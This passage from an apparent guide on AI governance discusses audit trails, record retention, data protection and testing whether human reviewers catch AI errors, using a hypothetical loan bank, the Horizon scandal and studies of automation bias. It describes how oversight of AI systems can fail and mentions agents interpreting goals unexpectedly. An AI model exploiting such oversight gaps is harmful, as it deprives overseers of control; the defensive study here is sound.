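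A longer interval between timestamps leaves more time to alter records undetected. If the bank sends one fingerprint a day at 6 p.m., anyone who controls the log has until then to rewrite the morning's reviews. A timestamp also proves only that a record existed by a certain time, so a lie that someone entered at 2:42 p.m. would still get a valid timestamp.

People whose work a log describes should have no power to change it, because this separation of duties makes both rewriting and false entries harder. A 2025 draft of *Annex 11* from PIC/S, an international scheme for inspectors of medicine manufacturing, would let only an administrator with no part in the regulated work change the audit trail's settings or the system clock, and each change would create its own entry. The draft also treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. Under guidance on clinical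 trials and laboratories that the Danish Medicines Agency (2024) quotes, a system should automatically record when an administrator switches the audit trail off and on again.

At the bank, the head of consumer lending should have no administrator rights over the decision log, and the engineers who run the log should have no control over the stored timestamps. A manager acting alone could then no longer erase the record of a mistake, though two employees could still conspire to do so.

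Write-once storage accepts new records but lets no one change or delete existing ones until a set date. It prevents tampering, whereas a hash chain only reveals it. However, it also preserves false entries and makes personal data harder to delete.

#### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office relied on Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system when it accused sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, of theft and false accounting. The Post Office and other prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, with the Post Office bringing most of them. For years it denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

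In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu employees could do this, and that errors in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls. For part of the period, Fujitsu's logs recorded when its most privileged users logged on and off but not what they did.

Remote access could undermine the evidence for a particular shortfall even if it had not caused that shortfall. The prosecutions depended on the assumption that a branch's entries came from the branch. Once that assumption failed, the accounts alone could not show who was responsible. The loan bank should list every route by which its staff or suppliers can change a decision record, log each use, and give the list to examiners without waiting to be asked.

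### Precedents in medicine and finance

Regulators of medicines and securities have dealt with these problems for decades. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that the agency requires, for example in drug manufacturing. The current text on eCFR, the US government's website for federal regulations, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, so operators don't record their own actions. The same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) prohibits changes from obscuring earlier information.

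In the weekly-wage case, if the bank overwrote the monthly income of €640 with the correct €2,773, nobody could later understand why the system had recommended a decline. The bank should add the correction as a new entry and keep the old one legible.

The FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement, although inspectors can still object to a missing trail under other drug rules.

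The EU's equivalent is weaker as written. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computerised systems in medicine manufacturing, firms need only consider an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. The 2025 draft would require one wherever users can create, change or delete data. The trail would have to record the user, the old and new values, the time and the reason.

The draft would also have someone not directly involved in the work review the trail, so that it doesn't go unread. The reviewer would concentrate on risky changes, because reading every entry may not be effective. At the bank, the reviewer might look at decisions that someone changed after the refusal letter went out.

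A new Annex 22 would cover AI in medicine manufacturing. According to PharmTech (2026), the draft says that generative AI should not be used in critical applications, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reconsider after industry objected. EMA organised a two-day workshop on the question, starting on 30 June 2026. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported that officials were still working through about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 in April. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final texts of both annexes to the European Commission. Adoption was still unconfirmed in early December, so firms should continue to follow the 2011 version of Annex 11.

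#### Write-once storage or an audit trail

US securities brokers can choose between two kinds of protection for their electronic records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) originally required them to keep any electronic records in write-once storage. The SEC wrote this requirement in 1997, when optical disks were the main way to store electronic records (Federal Register, 2022).

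In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. Under its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a broker may use an ordinary system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to recreate the original record.

Brokers' comments show why the old rule worked poorly. Fidelity told the SEC that write-once records were hard to search, so examiners typically asked for data from the firm's working systems instead. Another broker said its write-once system was expensive and served no purpose except compliance. Firms were therefore paying to protect a copy that examiners usually did not inspect. That copy could still settle a dispute, but only if someone compared it with the working data.

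The audit-trail option fixes this by protecting the working copy, but it relies more on whoever administers the system. The loan bank can combine the two approaches. Decision records change legitimately when an applicant appeals, so they need an audit trail. Fingerprints never need to change, so the bank can keep them in write-once storage.

Rule 17a-4 may change again. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned two recordkeeping proposals for October, but their publication was unconfirmed as of early December.

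### How long to keep records, and how to find them again

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, where the provider or deployer controls them | A period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| US Regulation B | Consumer credit applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant of its decision |
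| US securities rules | Business communications | Three years for brokers, five for investment advisers |

The AI Act periods come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke, and those for securities firms come from InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Six months is the minimum, but it is a poor choice for loans because an applicant may complain after the bank has deleted the evidence. The financial-services rules that govern EU banks' logs usually set longer periods.

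Even Regulation B's 25-month retention period can be too short, because an applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years. A US lender that deletes its records at the first opportunity can still be sued for almost three years afterwards, and may have to defend itself without them. If a lender learns that it is under investigation, Regulation B requires it to keep the relevant records until the matter ends, so its deletion software needs a way to exempt individual cases.

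Storage is cheap enough that it should not decide the matter. Suppose each of the 4,000 daily records takes 50 kilobytes, without copies of payslips and other documents:

- 4,000 × 50 KB = 200 MB a day
- 200 MB × 183 days ≈ 37 GB for six months
- 200 MB × 365 × 7 = 511 GB for seven years

Keeping document copies for the 1,000 declines adds 2 GB a day, or about 5.1 terabytes over seven years. All of this fits on one large hard drive, though the bank will want several copies in different places.

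Records also have to remain usable. The draft Annex 11 rejects "flat and locked files" that nobody can search or sort, and the SEC requires brokers to supply records and their audit trails in a reasonably usable electronic format. Under the 2011 Annex 11, firms should regularly test that they can restore their backups. The bank could, for example, run a quarterly drill in which staff pick 20 refusals from different years and have one working day to produce the complete record of each. This would reveal a lost encryption key or a broken link to a payslip before a judge asks for the record.

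### The conflict with data protection

After seven years, the bank would hold details of more than 10 million applications, including the incomes and debts of people it turned away. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. A data-protection officer will therefore want a reason for keeping each field, although an auditor would like the bank to keep everything.

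The AI Act lets data-protection law set a different retention period from its own six months. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except when a law requires the organisation to keep the data or the organisation needs them for legal claims. A rejected applicant therefore can't make the bank delete evidence that the law still requires, but the bank can't keep a payslip for decades just in case it proves useful. The bank should write down which claim or legal duty justifies the retention period for each type of record.

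Decision records can link to many documents instead of copying them. The record can hold a link to the payslip and the payslip's fingerprint, so the bank has only one file to protect and eventually delete. An auditor can use the fingerprint to check that the link still leads to the version the system used.

The record can also use pseudonyms, identifying people by a case number and a reviewer code such as R-117, while a separate system holds the names. A thief who steals only the log then learns less. The codes are still personal data when the bank holds them, because it can link them back to the names.

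The bank can also limit who sees what. One illustrative arrangement would be:

| Person | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | Daily totals | Always |
| Internal auditor | Full records, with reviewers shown as codes | For sampled cases |
| Complaints handler | The full record of one applicant | While a complaint is open |
| Examiner | Everything the law entitles them to, including names | On request |

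The system should log each lookup separately, because a hash chain can reveal changes to the records but not that an employee has read a neighbour's loan application.

#### Deleting a record without breaking the chain

The bank can erase a record without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the record's fingerprint. In the toy example, an auditor can still use 714 to check the third record after the bank has erased the second.

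However, anyone who knows the previous fingerprint can work out what the bank deleted by trying 4721 and 4722 to see which gives 714. Real decision records can be almost as easy to guess if they contain only a few standard fields. The bank should therefore add a long random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint, and delete that number with the record.

Write-once storage needs a different erasure method because it doesn't allow early deletion. The bank can encrypt each applicant's record with a separate key and destroy the key when the record is due for erasure. It should check beforehand that its data-protection authority accepts this as erasure.

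#### The reviewers' own privacy

Records of human oversight also record how employees work. The weekly-wage record shows that reviewer R-117 had a payslip open for four minutes. At 1,000 files a day, the bank builds a detailed history of how fast each reviewer reads and how often they disagree with the machine.

Ranking staff by this history would be intrusive and would damage the evidence. Reviewers who know that managers reward long reading times can leave a payslip open while they answer email. But a complete ban on using individual figures would harm applicants by protecting a reviewer who confirms every refusal in four seconds. A reasonable compromise is to use team figures for staffing and require approval from two people, one of them outside the lending department, before anyone uses a reviewer's code to identify them. The bank should tell reviewers in advance what it records and what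 could lead it to identify them.

If this monitoring used AI to score the loan reviewers, the scoring tool would need its own tier and oversight file, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate workers' performance. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

### When a supplier holds the evidence

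Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. The software vendor, the cloud company and the model's developer may each hold some of these.

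The AI Act only partly closes this gap, because providers and deployers have to keep logs only if they control them. If the vendor runs the loan software and keeps the logs, the bank could comply with Article 26(6) and still have little to show an applicant. The draft Annex 11 is stricter. A medicine manufacturer that outsources work would remain fully responsible for maintaining the evidence and giving it to inspectors. Its contracts would also need an exit strategy that lets it keep control of its data.

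The SEC's rules contain a useful test of whether a broker has independent access to its records. A cloud company that stores the records may file a simpler undertaking with the SEC if the broker can access them without first asking the company to transfer or decrypt them. In the undertaking, the company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises not to impede examiners.

SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, wants to abolish these undertakings. According to InvestmentNews, SIFMA argues that they have become a major hurdle to using cloud services and that the SEC has rarely if ever used one to obtain a broker's documents. The objection has some force, but it applies more to the paperwork than to independent access, since a firm that can open its own records at any time seldom needs an undertaking from its supplier.

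Besides securing the contract terms described earlier, the bank should save its own copy of the loan system's output, model version and settings at the time of each decision. By the time someone complains, the vendor may have deleted its logs or gone out of business. The vendor could also sign each output digitally, so that both companies would have proof of what the model returned and neither could change its record unnoticed.

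#### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

A supplier can also know very little about how a customer uses its model. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

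Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

These reports do not establish that Claude contributed to the strike or that any records are missing. The military may hold records that Anthropic cannot see. Amodei's statement that a human decides can only describe how the system is supposed to work. Showing what happened at Minab would require the military's own records of what Maven and Claude produced, who reviewed it, and what that person could see and had time to check.

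## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Good records show what a reviewer saw and did, but not whether the review improved the decision. To test that, an organisation must establish which decisions were right, then compare the errors that remain after review with those the system would have made alone.

### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research gives little reason to think people can. Green argued that these policies can do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets the agency blame the reviewer afterwards. He would require agencies to justify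 using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Other scholars accept much of this evidence but still see a use for human reviewers. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides correcting errors, reviewers can explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the person affected with dignity. A bank might reasonably keep its loan reviewers for those purposes, but then it shouldn't count them as protection against wrong refusals. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed "institutionalised distrust" in 2023, which means designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers may be careless or biased.

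Much of the research available to Green used volunteers on unfamiliar tasks, so trained professionals might do better. Several studies have since tested professionals.

### What professionals do with wrong outputs

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment the EDPS cites, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

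Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from missing its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Half received correct advice from a language model. The other half received advice with planted errors in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the first group. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

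Both experiments contained far more errors than a system in regular use should, and rare errors are harder to find. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images resembling airport baggage scans for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If loan reviewers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as the model improves and its errors become rarer.

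Reviewers can also fail as overseers even when they often disagree with the machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a small loan to repay.

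The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how the applicants would perform. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, using the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

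The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead. They followed the advice only weakly. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the rival's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to disregard a machine's advice algorithm aversion.

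The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support the first claim better than the second. The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, so it doesn't show how the discriminatory AI would have decided on its own. The people who had its advice followed it only weakly, so they probably reduced the effect of its bias. The more useful lesson for the bank is that reviewers can override an AI constantly and still let its bias affect decisions.

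#### Combining people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The published version covers 370 results from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

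The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one of the experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. MIT Sloan similarly lists tasks in which humans outperform the AI among those where combining the two is most likely to succeed. A person who is worse than the AI at a task often can't tell which of its outputs to reject.

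The bank can't assume that adding a reviewer improves its decisions, but it also can't conclude from these averages that its own reviewers make them worse. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and a loan reviewer may have information that the model lacks.

#### Reviewing agents

There is less evidence about people who supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works, which could be a sensible response to a stream of routine requests. The data don't show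 whether they interrupted at the right moments, and only a test with known errors could show that.

### Where human oversight has worked

Some reviewers catch an algorithm's errors on the job. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Besides seeing the score, they had heard the call and could look up the family's history.

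The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden, which included about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, the usual practice.

Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026. To see how many cancers each method had missed, they counted those that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds:

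| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group did not have more false alarms than the comparison group. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

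The design probably worked because the AI score directed the radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists were also experts who could do the task without the AI. Cancers were far more common among the high-scoring scans than the rest, which may have helped because reviewers tend to miss rare targets. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, which may account for some of the extra cancers found.

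Independent judgement seems to matter too. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the doctors and models made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. The analysis combined separate diagnoses rather than showing doctors the AI's answer and asking them to approve it, so it gives the bank another reason to have reviewers enter a provisional view before they see the recommendation.

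#### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can catch errors today may lose that ability by relying on the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

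This was an observational study, so something else may explain the result. For example, the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have missed more. But the result is worrying enough for the bank to check its own staff, because reviewers have to decide applications without a recommendation if the risk officer stops the loan system. The bank could give each reviewer a few files a week without a recommendation, which would maintain the skill and show whether it is declining.

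### Four measures that can mislead

Most organisations already collect figures about their reviewers, and the easiest to collect is the override rate. A rate near zero can mean that the model is very good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. In this illustration, each column describes 1,000 recommended declines:

| | Good model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
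| Wrong recommendations | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong refusals sent | 0 | 48 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these banks apart. A higher rate is just as ambiguous because reviewers may be correcting errors or, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, following their own preferences. Sudden changes are more informative. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% in a week when the model hasn't changed, the cause is probably a change in the reviewers or their screen.

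Review time is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one, because a file can stay open unread. A four-minute average can hide very short reviews if half the files take eight minutes and the other half take a few seconds. The bank should also compare review times for simple and complicated files. A reviewer who spends the same time on an applicant with one salary as on one with three part-time jobs is probably not reading closely.

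Agreement between reviewers sounds like a sign of quality, but two people who confirm everything agree perfectly. Even random decisions can produce high agreement. If two reviewers each override 5% of files at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and would be zero here. Two reviewers with a high kappa can still both be wrong, for example if they believed the same misleading summary.

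Reversals on appeal come closer to measuring real errors, but they depend on who appeals. Of 48 people with wrong refusals, perhaps five will complain, and those five may be unusually confident or well informed. People who received loans they can't afford have no refusal to appeal. Reversals can also fall without any drop in errors, for example if the refusal letter makes the appeal procedure harder to find. If the person who hears the appeal sees the AI's score first, they may repeat the original mistake.

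### Placing known errors in the queue

Airports have used a more direct test for years. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then notifies the screener that the image was a test. The bank can similarly place outputs it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, in a reviewer's queue.

To make a seeded file, the bank takes an application that experienced lenders agree it should approve, changes the identifying details and attaches a recommendation to decline. The recommendation should contain a mistake that the system could make in practice and that a reviewer can find from the evidence on the screen. The bank must not send out any letter based on the file, and the result should not affect a real applicant's case. The bank also needs a protected list of the seeded files so that it can exclude them from its lending figures and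 an auditor can check the test score.

If the bank seeds 40 errors over 20 working days, reviewers see two a day among 1,000 files. Seeding all 40 in one day would make errors unusually common and so easier to find, and reviewers would soon guess they were being tested.

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of the 40, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 55% to 82%, so the reviewers might be missing anywhere from about 18% to 45% of such errors. If they catch 32 next time, chance could easily explain the difference. With 160 seeded errors and the same 70% catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 62% and 77%.

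The total can also hide a particular weakness. The 28 catches might break down like this:

| Seeded mistake | Caught |
|---|---|
| Weekly wage read as monthly | 9 of 10 |
| Same debt counted twice | 8 of 10 |
| Another person's credit record | 8 of 10 |
| Credit record three months out of date | 3 of 10 |

Ten cases of each kind are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the last row is a good reason to look at how the screen displays the date of a credit record. The results are much less reliable for individual reviewers. Most of the 33 reviewers will see only one or two seeded errors, so ranking them by score would be unfair as well as intrusive.

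Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that someone has thought of. The best models for seeded errors are real past ones, and the bank should keep adding new examples because reviewers will learn to recognise a stale set. It should tell reviewers in advance that it runs such tests, but not when, and show them the answers afterwards. In interviews that Gaudeul and colleagues held after their experiment, participants complained that they never learned whether AI-supported decisions had been right.

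### The net effect of a review

Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. In this example, 50 of the day's 1,000 recommended declines are wrong. Reviewers catch 35 of them, the same 70% as in the seeded test, but they also overturn 38 of the 950 correct declines, or 4%.

| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong approvals | 0 | 38 |
| **Total errors** | **50** | **53** |

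The reviewers did well at the job the policy describes, but the bank still made three more errors than it would have without them. Their 73 overrides were 7.3% of the files, within the 1% to 10% that the bank's oversight file treats as normal, so the override rate would not have triggered an alarm.

The general condition is simple. If *w* of *N* recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch a share *c* of those and overturn a share *f* of the correct ones, then review reduces the number of errors only when:

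*c* × *w* > *f* × (*N* − *w*)

With the figures above, *f* has to be below about 3.7%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the model improves. If the vendor reduces the wrong declines from 50 to 10 and the reviewers' accuracy stays the same, they will catch 7 and wrongly overturn about 40, leaving about 43 errors, compared with 10 without review.

To estimate how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, which a test with seeded errors can't measure, the bank could have two senior lenders assess a random sample of about 210 real declines without seeing the AI's output or the reviewers' decisions. They would probably find that about 200 were correct. If reviewers had overturned 8 of those, the estimated rate would be 4%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. That interval includes 3.7%, the rate at which review adds as many errors as it removes, so the bank would need a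 larger sample to know whether its review reduces errors.

Even the senior lenders can be wrong. A hospital eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, but a bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Some banks therefore approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay. Some of these loans will fail, so the bank should limit the amounts and avoid lending to anyone who plainly can't afford the repayments.

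#### When one kind of error is worse

Counting errors treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad, which they seldom are. The review in the example prevents 35 wrong refusals and creates 38 wrong approvals, so it is worthwhile, before staff costs, if a wrong refusal does at least 9% more harm than a wrong approval (38 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.09). If the less harmful error counts as one unit of harm, the review cuts total harm from 100 units to 68 when a wrong refusal is twice as bad, but raises it from 50 to 91 when a wrong approval is twice as bad.

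How much weight to give wrong refusals and wrong approvals depends on whose harm counts. The bank loses only the profit on one loan when it wrongly refuses an applicant, but it can lose most of the money lent when it wrongly approves one. The refused applicant may lose a car they need for work. But a loan that an applicant can't repay harms them too, so lenient reviewers don't always help applicants. The bank should agree on the weights with someone from outside the lending department before it sees the results, because almost any review can look successful under weights chosen afterwards.

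The balance is clearer in other systems. A wrongly held transfer usually does less harm than a successful fraud, so the bank can accept many unnecessary holds for each fraud it prevents. It should still check which customers the errors affect, because reviewers may give the benefit of the doubt mainly to people like themselves.

### Supervisors disagree about the human in the loop

Financial supervisors have begun to question the review of individual outputs for some of the same reasons. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that such checks were inadequate and that firms should make someone responsible for the whole process, as Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called it "unlikely to be realistic" to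 rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes.

The industry largely agrees. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants from banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which "traditional manual oversight" was judged a poor fit for the technology. Firms save money if they need fewer reviewers, so their view deserves some caution.

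Canada's directive reserves the final decision for a human at its two highest impact levels, and the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a biometric match. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't say that a person must approve each output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for requiring providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias without directly regulating the bias. A provider could therefore give reviewers a good warning about automation bias, and they could still accept nearly every error.

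The FSB consulted in June on a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and published firmer final guidance on 15 October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version calls for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses, with clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

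These positions are fairly close, since Breeden objected to relying on approval for *all* agent actions and the FSB wants approval for the risky ones. A manager responsible for the whole lending process would still need to know whether reviewers notice a misread wage. Where the law requires individual review, a poor test result is a reason to fix the review. Where it doesn't, the bank may do better to move the reviewers to work where they catch more errors, such as investigating unusual totals.

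### How often to test

The bank should test its reviewers before a high- or critical-tier system goes live, then at intervals that depend on the tier.

| Internal tier | Regular test | Extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None beyond the auditors' yearly sample | After a group of similar complaints |
| Moderate | 40 seeded errors a year | After a major change to the model or the reviewers' screen |
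| High | 40 seeded errors a quarter; a blind rereading of about 210 real files a year | As above, and after a large change in staffing or workload |
| Critical | 40 seeded errors a month where people approve outputs; a monthly unannounced simulated failure where they monitor | As above, and after every serious incident |

At 10 minutes a file, the quarterly test of 40 seeded errors takes less than seven hours of reviewing, while the loan reviewers spend 167 hours a day on real declines. Having two people reread 210 files takes about 70 hours, so the bank does that once a year.

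Nobody reviews the loan system's approvals individually, so the bank has to test the oversight of them differently. It could add some loans that the borrowers plainly can't afford to the monthly sample that staff reread. For the fraud blocker, it could simulate a faulty update on a copy of the system, at both noon and 3 a.m., and time how long the person on duty takes to notice and switch to the simple rules.

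The bank also needs to set a pass mark before testing starts. If it expects reviewers to catch 70% of errors and sets the mark at 28 out of 40, a team that does catch 70% on average will fail about two tests in five. With a pass mark of 24, that team would fail about 6% of the time, while a team that catches half of the errors would fail about 87% of the time.

### What to do after a failed test

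If reviewers catch only 20 of the 40 errors, the bank should protect applicants before it looks for the cause. It could require a second review of the kinds of files where people missed errors, and hold the letters until that review is finished. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed must suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. A single bad test won't always be reason to think so, but the bank should record its conclusion and the reasons for it.

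Watching a few reviewers work through the files they missed will often reveal the cause, such as too little time or a mistake they never learned to recognise. If reviewers accept the AI's answer without thinking, a reminder probably won't be enough. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that making people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, so the bank shouldn't choose a screen by asking reviewers which they prefer.

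The seeded errors that reviewers missed harmed nobody, but they suggest that reviewers missed real errors too. If 50 declines a day are wrong and reviewers miss half, the bank sends 25 wrong refusals a day, or 1,575 over a quarter with 63 working days. The bank should trace and correct these refusals, as it would after an audit finding, starting with files that match the patterns reviewers missed, such as outdated credit records.

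The bank then repeats the test with new seeded errors, since reviewers will remember the old ones. If a second remedy also fails, the bank should stop counting the review as a safeguard and raise its estimate of the system's residual risk. It might reduce that risk by letting the AI recommend declines only for simple applications and sending the rest to lenders who decide without it. If the risk is still too high for the tier, the bank should withdraw the system until it has oversight that works.
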